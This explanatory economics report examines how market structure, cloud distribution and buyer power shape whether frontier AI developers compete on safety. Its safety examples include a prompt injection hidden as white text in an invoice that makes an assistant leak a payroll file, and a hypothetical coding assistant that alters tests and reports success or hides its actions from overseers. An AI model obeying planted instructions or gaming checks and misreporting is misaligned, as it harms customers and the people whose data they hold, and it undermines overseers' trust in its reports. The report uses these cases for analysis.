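# How market structure and buyer power affect whether frontier AI developers compete on safety

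## What is sold, who buys it, and what makes one model safer than another?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They sell access to their models to businesses, governments and private individuals, either directly or through a distributor such as a cloud marketplace, an app store, or an API marketplace, which lets a customer's software call many developers' models through one account. Developers compete on price, speed and capability. They can also compete on safety, by offering a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes than a rival's or is harder for criminals to misuse. Whether this is profitable depends on who the buyers are, how much choice they have and how much they can tell about a model's safety.

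Customers pay for most of what a developer sells by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes, though individuals often pay a fixed monthly subscription (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*). *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper by Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides demand into enterprises, consumers, governments and the developer's own internal use, such as building its next model. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from enterprises, while OpenAI leans more towards consumers. Gertz and Kilcrease expect enterprises and governments to be the more cautious buyers. Internal use has no outside buyer, so no customer asks for the safety measures the developer applies there.

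### One request, from the user to the developer

Suppose an accountant at a building firm uploads a supplier's invoice to a bookkeeping assistant and asks whether the amounts are right. The company that built the assistant has never trained a model. Its application sends the invoice, along with the company's own instructions, to Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the marketplace where Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers. The answer comes back the same way, and the accountant may never learn which model wrote it.

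The bookkeeping company sets the price of the accountant's subscription, and Anthropic sets the price per token that the bookkeeping company pays. Under the terms collected in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude there and charges its published rates unless the parties agree otherwise. (AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models in its own name.) The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Suppose the subscription is $30 a month and the accountant uses $10 worth of tokens. If AWS keeps 16%, the average for cloud marketplaces in 2025 as calculated in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Anthropic receives $8.40. Running the model costs Anthropic perhaps $4, some of which may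 go back to Amazon, because Amazon also rents it computing power. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic and a rival developer.

Now suppose the invoice contains an instruction in white text on a white background, the assistant follows it, and the building firm's payroll file goes to a thief. The building firm complains to the bookkeeping company, with which it has a contract, and the bookkeeping company can recover little from Anthropic. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which match the Bedrock version on these points, the customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose, and Anthropic supplies them "as is". Damages exclude lost profits and are capped at the previous 12 months' fees. A bookkeeping company that spent $50,000 on Claude in a year and faces $2 million in claims could recover at most $50,000. Anthropic promises to defend customers against outsiders' lawsuits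 without that cap, but only in intellectual property cases. Its *Service Specific Terms* also disclaim responsibility for the cloud platforms that host its models. These are one developer's standard terms; a large customer may negotiate better ones, and other developers may divide the risk differently.

The employees whose salaries leaked are worse placed, since they have no contract with the bookkeeping company, AWS or Anthropic. They could sue, but the law on who is liable for an AI incident is unsettled. Gertz and Kilcrease want legislators to settle it in advance rather than leave courts to decide case by case. If the employees sued Anthropic over data that the bookkeeping company had supplied, the bookkeeping company's contract would generally require it to defend the case.

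A developer has reason to prevent harm even where it owes no damages, because customers can end the contract at any time by giving notice, and metered revenue stops when they do. This motivates the developer to prevent failures that customers notice and care about, but much less so when a failure goes unnoticed or harms someone other than the customer.

### Some terms from economics

Market structure means how many sellers and buyers there are, how large each is and how easily others can enter. In AI it can change within months. Korinek and Vipra (2024) write in *Concentrating Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the market alone in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced better models than the original GPT-4. Based on the scores they cite, users comparing answers blind would have preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58 percent of the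 time. Many observers then thought that prices barely covered the cost of serving customers, which is roughly what economists expect when sellers of near-identical products undercut one another.

Margin is the price minus the cost of serving one more unit. If a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $4 to produce, the margin is $6, and the developer must pay for distribution, training, salaries and any safety research out of that. Operating margin also subtracts research and overheads. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, as reported by Hindustan Times, the company made an operating profit of $974 million on sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an operating margin of about 8 percent. A developer can earn a healthy margin on every token and still lose money overall if it spends heavily on its next model.

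Buyer power is the ability of a distributor or large customer to get better terms because it can refuse to deal or turn to another supplier. An application company that spends $10 million a year and has already tested a rival's model can bargain for a discount or an exemption from a rule it dislikes, while a student on a monthly plan can't. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic told investors its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Such concentration makes buyer power possible, but how much those customers have depends on how easily they could leave and how easily Anthropic could replace them.

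Products can differ in quality in two ways. Vertical differentiation is a difference where all buyers agree which product is better, though some will pay more for it than others. Everyone prefers a model that makes fewer errors in spreadsheets, but a bank will pay more for it than a hobbyist. Horizontal differentiation is a difference that some buyers like and others dislike. For example, a chatbot that declines to write erotica suits a school but annoys a novelist. OpenAI reportedly planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and then shelved it indefinitely, according to Gertz and Kilcrease.

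### Three kinds of safety

Only part of safety is a vertical quality like accuracy. This part, private safety, benefits the customer through fewer harmful errors in its own product and fewer leaks of its own files. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that enterprises want models that are easily controlled and understood, which is a form of private safety. He added that the same properties are necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, customers who pay for control in their own interest also pay for some of everybody else's protection. However, Amodei is selling these models, and his argument covers only the properties that serve both customers and the public.

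External safety is safety that benefits people outside the sale. It includes protection against misuse and against loss of control, in which a highly autonomous system pursues aims that its makers never intended and cannot easily correct. The bookkeeping company benefits from external safety only as a member of the public, and it gets that benefit whether it buys the safer model or a cheaper one.

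Some customers also dislike certain safeguards: refusals, monitoring and delayed release. These safeguards often provide external safety, but a developer can also protect outsiders without any customer noticing, for example by guarding its model against theft. Other measures slightly inconvenience every customer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), customers can start at once with models from most providers, but must submit a one-time usage form before they first use Anthropic's. Delay can be a much larger inconvenience. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release after the model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws, and companies that would have liked to use it on their own code had to do without.

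Gertz and Kilcrease point out that safeguards against misuse are imperfect and need continual investment, and that each firm decides whether to provide them and how much to spend. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards.

### What a buyer can check

Economists sort a product's attributes by when a buyer can verify them. A buyer can check search attributes, such as the price per token or the length of document a model accepts, before purchase. A buyer learns about experience attributes by using the product. After a month, for example, the bookkeeping company knows how often Claude misreads a total and how often it refuses a harmless question. A buyer cannot check credence attributes even after using the product.

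Much of safety is close to a credence good, one whose quality buyers can't readily judge even after using it, because the failures that matter are rare. For example, one model might obey a malicious instruction in 1 of every 100,000 hostile documents, and another in 1 of every 10,000. If a buyer tests each on 1,000 such documents, the safer model has about a 99% chance of passing without a failure, and the other about a 90% chance. So in roughly nine trials out of ten, both models get perfect scores and the buyer can't tell which is safer, although one is ten times as likely to fail. Larger trials help, but they cost money, and an attacker who knows the product won't stick to the documents in the test. A later section covers the theory of how sellers behave when buyers are in this position.

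### Four examples

Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a document is the clearest private benefit of the four. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it processes as text, and can mistake one for the other. Resistance to this protects the customer and anyone whose data the customer holds. The developer pays for the training and testing, and customers may get slower answers or false alarms. A bank can hire specialists to attack the product before signing. A small bookkeeping company will probably rely on the developer's published tests and discover other weaknesses only through use, if at all, because a successful theft may go unnoticed. Still, all legitimate buyers want this protection, and the liability cap leaves most of any loss with them, so they have reason to pay for it.

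A model's refusal to help with a weapon benefits the people the weapon might have killed, who are not parties to the sale. The developer also gains if it avoids a scandal or a lawsuit, but an accountant who uses the model for invoices gets no better product. The developer pays to build and maintain the safeguard, which also hinders customers whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as a vaccine laboratory whose questions about a virus the model wrongly refuses. Anyone can check that a model declines a blunt request, but testing whether it would hold out against a patient expert takes people with dangerous knowledge and permission to use it. The laboratory therefore runs into wrongful refusals every week without ever seeing the safeguard's benefit. A rival with a looser safeguard could truthfully advertise fewer refusals.

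A model's low tendency to deceive its operators, the people and companies that deploy and supervise it, has both private and external value. Suppose an operator asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant alters the tests and reports success. The customer is left with broken software. A capable system might also conceal what it is doing from the people responsible for stopping it, and the harm could then reach far beyond the customer. The developer pays for the research and training. Customers who check the work will catch ordinary false reports, so that part of honesty is an experience attribute. But they cannot tell whether a model that behaves well under observation would also do so unobserved. The developer cannot tell with any confidence either. Gertz and Kilcrease describe interpretability, the effort to understand why a model acts as it does, as still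 a significant challenge. Honesty when unobserved is therefore close to a credence attribute for the seller as well as the buyer, which makes it awkward to advertise and hard to write into a contract.

Of these examples, customers are most likely to resist the storage of prompts to detect misuse. A single request may look harmless even when a hundred from the same account, read together, show that someone is assembling an attack, so the developer has to keep requests for a while to find the pattern. Potential victims benefit, but the developer pays for storage and analysts, and the customer's confidential material sits on another company's computers. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on that material, but it may have to hand the material over to a court, and any stored documents can leak. Some customers therefore insist on zero data retention, a contract term under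 which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. A buyer can read the retention terms before signing, so the promise is a search attribute. The buyer has to trust that the developer deletes the data on time and that keeping it helps catch anyone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, lists data retention for Anthropic's Fable model among several reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, but does not separate its effect from that of stronger rivals and less popular models.

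Real developers have motives besides profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside its stockholders' returns (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). OpenAI has the same legal form. People disagree about how much this duty improves safety; thezvi, reading the same filing, thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. To find out what the market contributes, we have to set those motives aside and ask which of these a developer that sought only profit would supply without being asked: resistance to hidden instructions, refusal to help with weapons, honesty towards operators, and the monitoring of prompts.

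## Who reaches the customer, and on what terms?

How many sales a developer loses by adding a safeguard depends on how easily customers can switch to another developer and on who controls access to those customers. In late 2026, a handful of companies train the most capable models, and three cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, deliver a large part of what businesses buy from these developers. The developers overtake one another every few months, while the cloud companies' position changes slowly.

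### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers at the start of September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 followed later that month and, in the view of the commentator thezvi, put Anthropic clearly back in front. Anthropic's revenue also shows how quickly newer models replace older ones. Anthropic told investors, in a passage quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, that models released in the six months to 30 September 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Some of that is habit, since customers tend to move to a developer's latest release, but no developer can rely on an old model's revenue for long.

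The strongest open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are close behind the frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The gap in everyday work may be wider, because developers can tune a model to do well on published tests. But a distributor that loses its deal with a frontier developer can still sell even a slightly weaker model. When AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen in its own name, it collects the customer's whole payment, whereas it collects a fee when it sells Claude.

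### Why there are few developers

Korinek and Vipra argue that the industry's cost structure favours a few sellers. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, so the largest seller can spread that cost over the most users. A general model can also serve programmers, lawyers and call centres, which spreads the cost further.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The $5.93 billion comes to 36 cents for every dollar of revenue. A rival with the same research bill and a tenth of the sales would have to spend $3.64 for every dollar it took in. It could cut its research and fall behind, or find a rich backer.

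The same costs also create opportunities for challengers. A leader whose models become outdated within months has to pay for training repeatedly, and each new generation gives any company that can raise the money another chance to compete. Fixed costs can therefore keep the number of developers small without determining which one leads.

### Concentrated developers, concentrated clouds

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal sellers score 1,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

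Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give a score of 2,770 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares. For cloud computing, Synergy Research Group estimated shares of 29% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google in the third quarter of 2025. Those shares give about 1,410, and smaller companies would add a little. By these estimates, the enterprise language model market was more concentrated than the cloud market.

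However, the score doesn't measure how long a company keeps its share. Menlo estimates that OpenAI had 50% of enterprise spending in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%, but within two years they had changed places. Amazon led the cloud market throughout. Customers can usually leave a developer more easily than a cloud company (Google is both). They can often redirect requests from Claude to GPT after a few days of testing, but moving their databases and applications to another cloud can take months or years.

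### What Anthropic pays its distributors

Anthropic has published more about distribution than its rivals because it had to describe its business to investors before it sold shares in November 2026. Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to the confidential draft filing that Reuters saw. Hindustan Times reports that the share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to the public filing of 26 October, and that Microsoft now sells Claude alongside Amazon and Google. The share has levelled off, but marketplace revenue has kept growing, from $2.16 billion in all of 2025 to about $7.8 billion in the first six months of 2026 (48% of $16.29 billion).

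The clouds' charges are harder to work out. For 2025, Reuters compared about $351 million of distribution fees with that $2.16 billion, which gives the figure of 16 cents per dollar. For the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reports only that fees to channel partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Anthropic's entire bill for sales, marketing and partnerships in that earlier period was $120 million, so the fees in the first half of 2026 were between $2.7 billion and $2.82 billion. (The article's sub-heading says $3.2 billion, but that is the total for sales, marketing and partnerships.) If all the fees went to the three clouds, they kept about 35 or 36 cents of every dollar, more than twice the rate of the year before.

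The clouds did not necessarily double their charge, because the payments may also cover other partners. Hindustan Times says Anthropic's channel partners "include" the cloud providers, while Tom's Hardware lists "channel partners and cloud platform resellers" separately. Neither names everyone who is paid or gives a rate for each. CRN's *Anthropic Takes Step Toward IPO Amid Channel Development* names Accenture, Infosys, Cognizant, Slalom and Leidos among Anthropic's other partners, without saying whether they receive fees of this kind. At the 2025 rate, the clouds would have earned about $1.3 billion in the half-year, leaving at least $1.4 billion for other partners. The clouds may also have negotiated a higher rate, but the 36% is only an upper limit on it.

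When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the cloud's cut as a marketing cost, saying that it sets the price and delivers the service itself. Reuters reports that OpenAI has told investors this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic responds that it follows established accounting practice. The dispute affects comparisons of the two companies' size much more than estimates of Anthropic's dependence on the clouds. If Anthropic counted only what it received after a 16% fee, the cloud share of its first-half revenue would fall from 48% to about 44%.

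Cloud companies also collect some customers' payments for Anthropic and hold the money for a while. At the end of 2025, they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Anthropic has its own contracts with those customers, but it warned investors that a dispute or delay at a cloud company could still hold up its cash.

### Why customers buy through a cloud

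A company that already runs its software on AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure has a contract and a security review in place, so it can buy Claude there as an addition to its monthly bill. If it buys from Anthropic directly, its lawyers and IT department have to approve a new supplier, which in a large organisation can take longer than building the application. Anthropic tells investors that selling through the clouds is an advantage because their sales networks reach customers at a scale that it thinks no single organisation could easily match.

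An existing spending commitment can be a stronger reason to buy through a cloud company. Large customers often commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud company in return for a discount, and purchases of AI models may count towards it. Suppose a retailer has promised AWS $20 million this year and expects to use only $17 million. If Claude purchases through Bedrock count towards the commitment, the retailer can buy $3 million of Claude there without spending more than it already owes. If it buys the same tokens directly, it pays Anthropic $3 million and still owes AWS $3 million for the shortfall. Anthropic would have to give the tokens away to match Bedrock's offer. A retailer that had already spent its $20 million would not have this reason to prefer AWS.

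How hard Anthropic and AWS can bargain with each other depends on how good their alternatives are. If AWS stopped selling Claude, Anthropic could still sell it directly and through the other two clouds, and some of AWS's customers would follow. The retailer with $3 million to use up would probably choose another model on Bedrock. AWS could offer its customers OpenAI's models, Amazon's own or an open-weight one, but it would lose its fee on Claude, and a customer who badly wanted Claude might start moving other work to Google or Microsoft.

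### The clouds as suppliers, investors and rivals

Anthropic would suffer far more if a cloud stopped supplying it with computing power. According to its amended filing of 2 November, it has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The payments are due as the clouds deliver the capacity, under contracts that run to 2033 with Google and 2036 with Amazon. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion a week earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

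These promises make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. The remainder includes equipment leases with Broadcom and up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of the total within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the third quarter's pace, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion.

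Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on compute, but its customers have made no matching promise to Anthropic. This contrast is central to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The customer base has since widened. Rijo counts about 250 customers that spent more than $10 million in the year to September 2026 and more than 1,900 that spent over $1 million. Even so, a safeguard that drove away a few of the biggest customers would immediately cut Anthropic's income but leave most of its computing bill unchanged.

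A failure by Anthropic would also hurt the cloud providers, which are counting on those minimum payments as they build data centres. But while computing power is scarce, the supplier has more bargaining power. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A cloud provider with spare chips can either rent them to Anthropic or use them for its own model. Anthropic says that moving work from one provider to another would be expensive and slow, but it uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it doesn't rely on any one designer.

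The cloud providers have their own models that compete with Claude: Google has Gemini, Amazon has Nova, and Microsoft develops its own models and owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic warns investors that a provider could favour its own products in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The providers can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. American companies must tell investors about anything that might seriously hurt them, so the warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought favouritism was possible, but it isn't evidence that any provider has done it.

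As investors, Amazon and Google have a strong reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and at the $83 a share for which Anthropic sold stock in November, each stake was worth more than $100 billion. A 1% rise in Anthropic's value is worth more than $1 billion to Amazon. At their 2025 rates, all three clouds together would have earned only a little more than that from Claude fees in the first half of 2026. If Amazon pushed customers from Claude to Nova, it might lose more on its Anthropic shares than it gained in sales. It is unclear how far the people who run Bedrock take this into account, since their own targets may depend on Bedrock's sales.

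Their stakes give the cloud providers little formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic says that mainly "strategic business partners" hold its non-voting Class N shares, and thezvi identifies Google and Amazon among them. The founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Contract terms also limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, though each can waive its own limit. The cloud providers have more influence through the conditions on their funding. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If it does, a safeguard that reduces Anthropic's sales could also reduce the investment it receives.

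### How OpenAI got out of its exclusive deal

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and was initially its exclusive cloud provider. Businesses could later buy OpenAI's proprietary models from OpenAI itself or through Azure, but AWS and Google Cloud couldn't sell them.

Microsoft gave up its position in stages. From January 2025 OpenAI could rent new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply it. In October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, Microsoft gave up that right of first refusal and received a stake worth about $135 billion, while Azure kept its exclusive right to OpenAI's API. Three weeks later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure, as tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reported. Microsoft also made Claude available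 to users of Copilot, its office assistant, and to Azure customers building their own applications. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the deal gave customers more choice.

In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI removed the last restriction by amending their agreement so that OpenAI could sell through any cloud. In June, City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* described Claude and GPT as both on sale through Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

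While the exclusive deal lasted, a company committed to AWS had a practical reason to choose Claude even if it slightly preferred GPT. Now it can compare the two under one contract and switch without involving its purchasing department, so it can more easily leave a developer whose refusals or data retention rules annoy it. A cloud provider can also recommend one developer's model when it is unhappy with the other's terms. But each developer can now have a dispute with one cloud provider and still reach business customers through two others.

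OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale, so the public can't yet see how much of its revenue comes through cloud providers or how much it pays them. Press reports have put Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. Unlike a marketplace fee, that cut also applies to OpenAI's direct sales.

### App stores and API marketplaces

When individuals subscribe to a chatbot inside an iPhone app, they pay through Apple, the distributor, whose standard commission on subscriptions is 30% in the first year and 15% after that. On a $20 monthly subscription, Apple takes $6 a month at first and $3 later. A developer can avoid the commission by persuading people to subscribe on its website, though many will subscribe in the app because it is more convenient.

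These commissions matter more to OpenAI, with its large consumer business, than to Anthropic. Subscriptions brought Anthropic $789 million in 2025, about 17% of its revenue. Even if every subscriber had paid through an app store at the full 30%, the stores would have taken about 5% of the company's revenue, and the true figure must be much lower. App store commissions can't account for all of the unexplained channel fees of 2026. If subscriptions were still 17% of revenue, the stores could have taken at most about $0.8 billion in the first half of the year, while the unexplained fees came to at least $1.4 billion.

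Customers can leave an API marketplace much more easily than phone users can avoid an app store. OpenRouter, the best-known marketplace, offers hundreds of models at the developers' own prices and adds a fee of about 5% when customers buy credit. A programmer can switch from Claude to GPT or Qwen by changing the model's name in a line of code, or set the software to pick the cheapest working model. The marketplace has little power to charge a high fee, because its customers could open accounts directly with the developers. But it makes developers easier to replace, which puts pressure on any whose model costs more or refuses more requests than the others listed.

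The table shows what each party needs from the others and what it could fall back on.

| Party | What it needs from others | What it could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others; the three clouds for 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026 | Direct sales; the remaining clouds if it loses one; several makes of chip |
| OpenAI | Computing power; clouds to reach businesses that prefer one contract; app stores to reach phone users | Direct sales; any of the three clouds; subscriptions sold on its website |
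| Amazon | Claude and GPT to attract customers to Bedrock; at least $110 billion of payments from Anthropic | Its own models and open-weight ones; other tenants for its data centres |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion of payments from Anthropic; outside models for customers who don't want Gemini | Gemini, its own chips, its own cloud and its own app store |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for Copilot and Azure; at least $44.9 billion of payments from Anthropic | Either developer in place of the other; its own models |
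| Open-weight developers | Companies willing to run their models for customers | Any host with suitable chips |
| Large business customers | A cloud they cannot leave quickly; whichever models suit their work | Other models in the same marketplace; buying directly |
| API marketplaces | Developers' permission to resell closed models | Open-weight models; other developers |
| Apple | Popular apps that keep people using iPhones | Many competing chatbots |

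## When do rival sellers choose to offer different quality?

Safety is one kind of quality, and economists have studied for half a century how sellers choose what quality to offer. Their classic models assume that buyers can see quality before they pay. That assumption is false for much of AI safety, and a later section drops it. We keep it here to ask whether developers would profit from offering different levels of safety even if customers could tell the levels apart.

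### One seller with one price

A monopolist that sells one product at one price can charge more if it improves the product, but only as much more as its least keen customer will pay, because a larger increase would drive that customer away. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, Spence (1975) argued that the resulting market failure occurs because prices don't reflect how much quality is worth to customers who would have bought anyway.

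Suppose a lone developer sells to 20 hospitals, which would each pay up to $1,000 a month, and 100 small shops, which would each pay up to $500. It earns the most by charging everyone $500, which brings in $60,000 a month. A new safeguard against malicious instructions would be worth $300 a month to each hospital, because hospitals hold patient records, but only $10 to each shop, for a total of $7,000 a month. But the developer can raise its price by only $10 without losing the shops, which would bring in an extra $1,200 a month. If the safeguard costs $5,000 a month to run, the developer won't supply it, even though its customers value it at more than it costs.

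The developer can also supply too much safety. Suppose the hospitals have their own security staff and gain nothing from the safeguard, while each shop values it at $60. The developer can now charge all 120 customers $60 more, including the hospitals, and collect $7,200 for a safeguard worth $6,000 to them in total. It would therefore supply the safeguard even if doing so cost $6,500, which is more than the safeguard is worth to its customers.

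To correct either mistake, a regulator would have to know how much all the customers value quality on average, which Spence called a difficult informational question. Even that average would leave out the patients, who don't buy the model but would suffer if a thief got their records.

A developer's marginal customers are those who could easily switch to a rival, such as programmers on an API marketplace. If these customers care less about safety than the banks and hospitals that find it hard to leave, a developer with one product and one price will choose a level of safety that suits the programmers.

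### Cheap versions and expensive ones

The lone developer could earn more by selling the hospitals a better version at a higher price. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a monopolist that can offer several versions but can't tell how much each customer values quality. Customers choose for themselves, so the seller must keep those who value quality most from choosing the cheaper version.

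Suppose one customer values each unit of quality at $4, another values it at $5, and a version of quality *q* costs *q*²/2 dollars to supply. Under competition, prices equal costs, and each customer buys quality until one more unit costs as much as it is worth, so the first buys a quality of 4 and the second a quality of 5. A monopolist could offer the same two versions and charge $16 for the lower-quality one, which is its full value to the first customer. But the second customer values that version at $20 and would gain $4 by buying it, so the monopolist has to offer that customer the same gain on the higher-quality version. The second customer values the higher-quality version at $25, so the monopolist can charge $21 for it. After costs of $8 and $12.50, the monopolist's profit is $16.50.

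Now suppose the seller cuts the cheap version's quality to 3 and its price to $12. The keen customer would gain only $3 by choosing it, so the seller can raise the price of the better version to $22. The seller makes 50 cents less on the cheap version and $1 more on the better one, so its profit rises to $17. If keen customers outnumbered the others by four to one, the seller would do best to drop the cheap version.

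Mussa and Rosen showed that this pattern holds generally. The customers who value quality most get the same quality they would under competition but pay more for it, and everyone else gets lower quality or nothing.

A developer could do this with private safety by reserving its best protection against hidden instructions for an enterprise plan. Adding the protection to the cheap plan might cost almost nothing, but leaving it out gives banks a reason to pay for the expensive one. If customers dislike a safeguard, the developer could instead charge more for a version without it. For example, a company with confidential files may pay extra for zero data retention, which would give the developer a reason to keep monitoring cheaper accounts, and even to make that monitoring more of a nuisance than necessary.

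Mussa and Rosen assumed that each version has its own cost per customer, as a car does. For software, Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, instead assume that the seller pays once to develop its best version and can then copy or degrade it at no cost. Society would then be best off if everyone received the best version. The monopolist may still degrade it for some customers, for the reason Mussa and Rosen gave. It also invests too little in the best version, so even the keenest customers get a worse product than they should. This is the problem Spence identified, because the extra revenue from improving that version depends on what the least keen of its buyers would pay.

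AI safety has both fixed costs and costs that grow with usage. Research into why models deceive people resembles the development cost in Dall'Ara and Sartori, since a developer pays for it once and can apply the results to every customer. Screening every request with a second model costs more as usage grows, as in Mussa and Rosen.

### Two rival sellers

If two sellers offer identical products, each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. They keep undercutting each other until the price equals the cost of serving a customer, and neither makes a profit. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) showed how sellers can avoid this by choosing different qualities.

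In this model, firms first decide whether to enter the market, then choose their quality, and finally set their prices. Price comes last because it is easier to change than the product. At each stage, firms can see what the others did in earlier stages. A firm choosing its quality therefore knows that matching its rival would start a price war. It does better to choose a lower quality and sell to customers who won't pay for the best. The higher-quality firm can then keep its price up, since it would rather lose those customers than cut its price for everyone.

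A standard version of this model, which Benassi, Chirco and Colombo (2005), in *Vertical Differentiation and the Distribution of Income*, solve in full, gives exact numbers. Quality costs nothing to produce, and neither does serving a customer. The better product has a quality of 1 and the rival's has a quality of *s*. A customer with a taste for quality of θ values the better product at θ and the rival's at θ*s*, where θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At prices *p*H for the better product and *p*L for the rival's, two customers mark the boundaries of the market:

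- A customer with θ = (*p*H − *p*L)/(1 − *s*) is indifferent between the two products, and everyone with a stronger taste buys the better one.
- A customer with θ = *p*L/*s* is indifferent between the rival's product and nothing, and everyone with a weaker taste buys nothing.

Each seller chooses the price that earns it the most given the other's price. The higher-quality seller charges *p*H = (1 − *s* + *p*L)/2, and the rival charges *p*L = *s* × *p*H/2. If *s* is 4/7, then *p*H is 1/4 and *p*L is 1/14.

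To put this in dollars, suppose there are 24,000 customers and the keenest would pay $100 a month for the better product. That product then costs $25 a month and 14,000 customers buy it. The rival's costs $7.14 and 7,000 buy it, while the remaining 3,000 buy nothing. The better seller earns $350,000 a month and its rival $50,000. (In the model's own units, the profits are 7/48 and 1/48.)

The table shows what happens if the rival chooses a different quality.

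| Rival's quality | Price of the better product | Price of the rival's product | Better seller's monthly profit | Rival's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $42.11 | $4.21 | $532,000 | $27,000 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | $25.00 | $7.14 | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.9 | $6.45 | $2.90 | $100,000 | $22,000 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Buyers will pay little for the rival's product at a quality of 0.2, but at 0.9 it is so similar to the better seller's that the two firms compete away most of their profit. Choi and Shin (1992), in *A Comment on a Model of Vertical Product Differentiation*, found that the rival does best at 4/7 of the better seller's quality, where it charges 2/7 of the better seller's price. Shaked and Sutton's model doesn't determine which firm becomes the better seller. In this example the better seller earns an extra $300,000 a month, so each firm would spend heavily to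 reach that position first.

If we read quality as private safety, the model predicts one safer, more expensive developer and one cheaper, less safe one. The cheaper developer would stay less safe even if it could catch up for free, because catching up would start a price war. The safer developer would have good reason to protect its lead.

All this depends on customers being willing to pay for the difference. A bank with millions of customers' records would pay far more than a hobbyist to prevent leaks, so customers plausibly differ enough in how much they value private safety. If they were more alike, the cheaper seller could disappear. By Shaked and Sutton's equations, it sells nothing at all unless the richest customer has more than twice the income of the poorest. (In their model, customers differ only in income, and richer ones pay more for quality.)

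Customers, as customers, place almost no value on external safety. If two models differ only in how well they resist misuse by criminals, the bank and the hobbyist treat them as identical, and competition drives their prices down to cost. A developer therefore can't avoid a price war by improving external safety alone.

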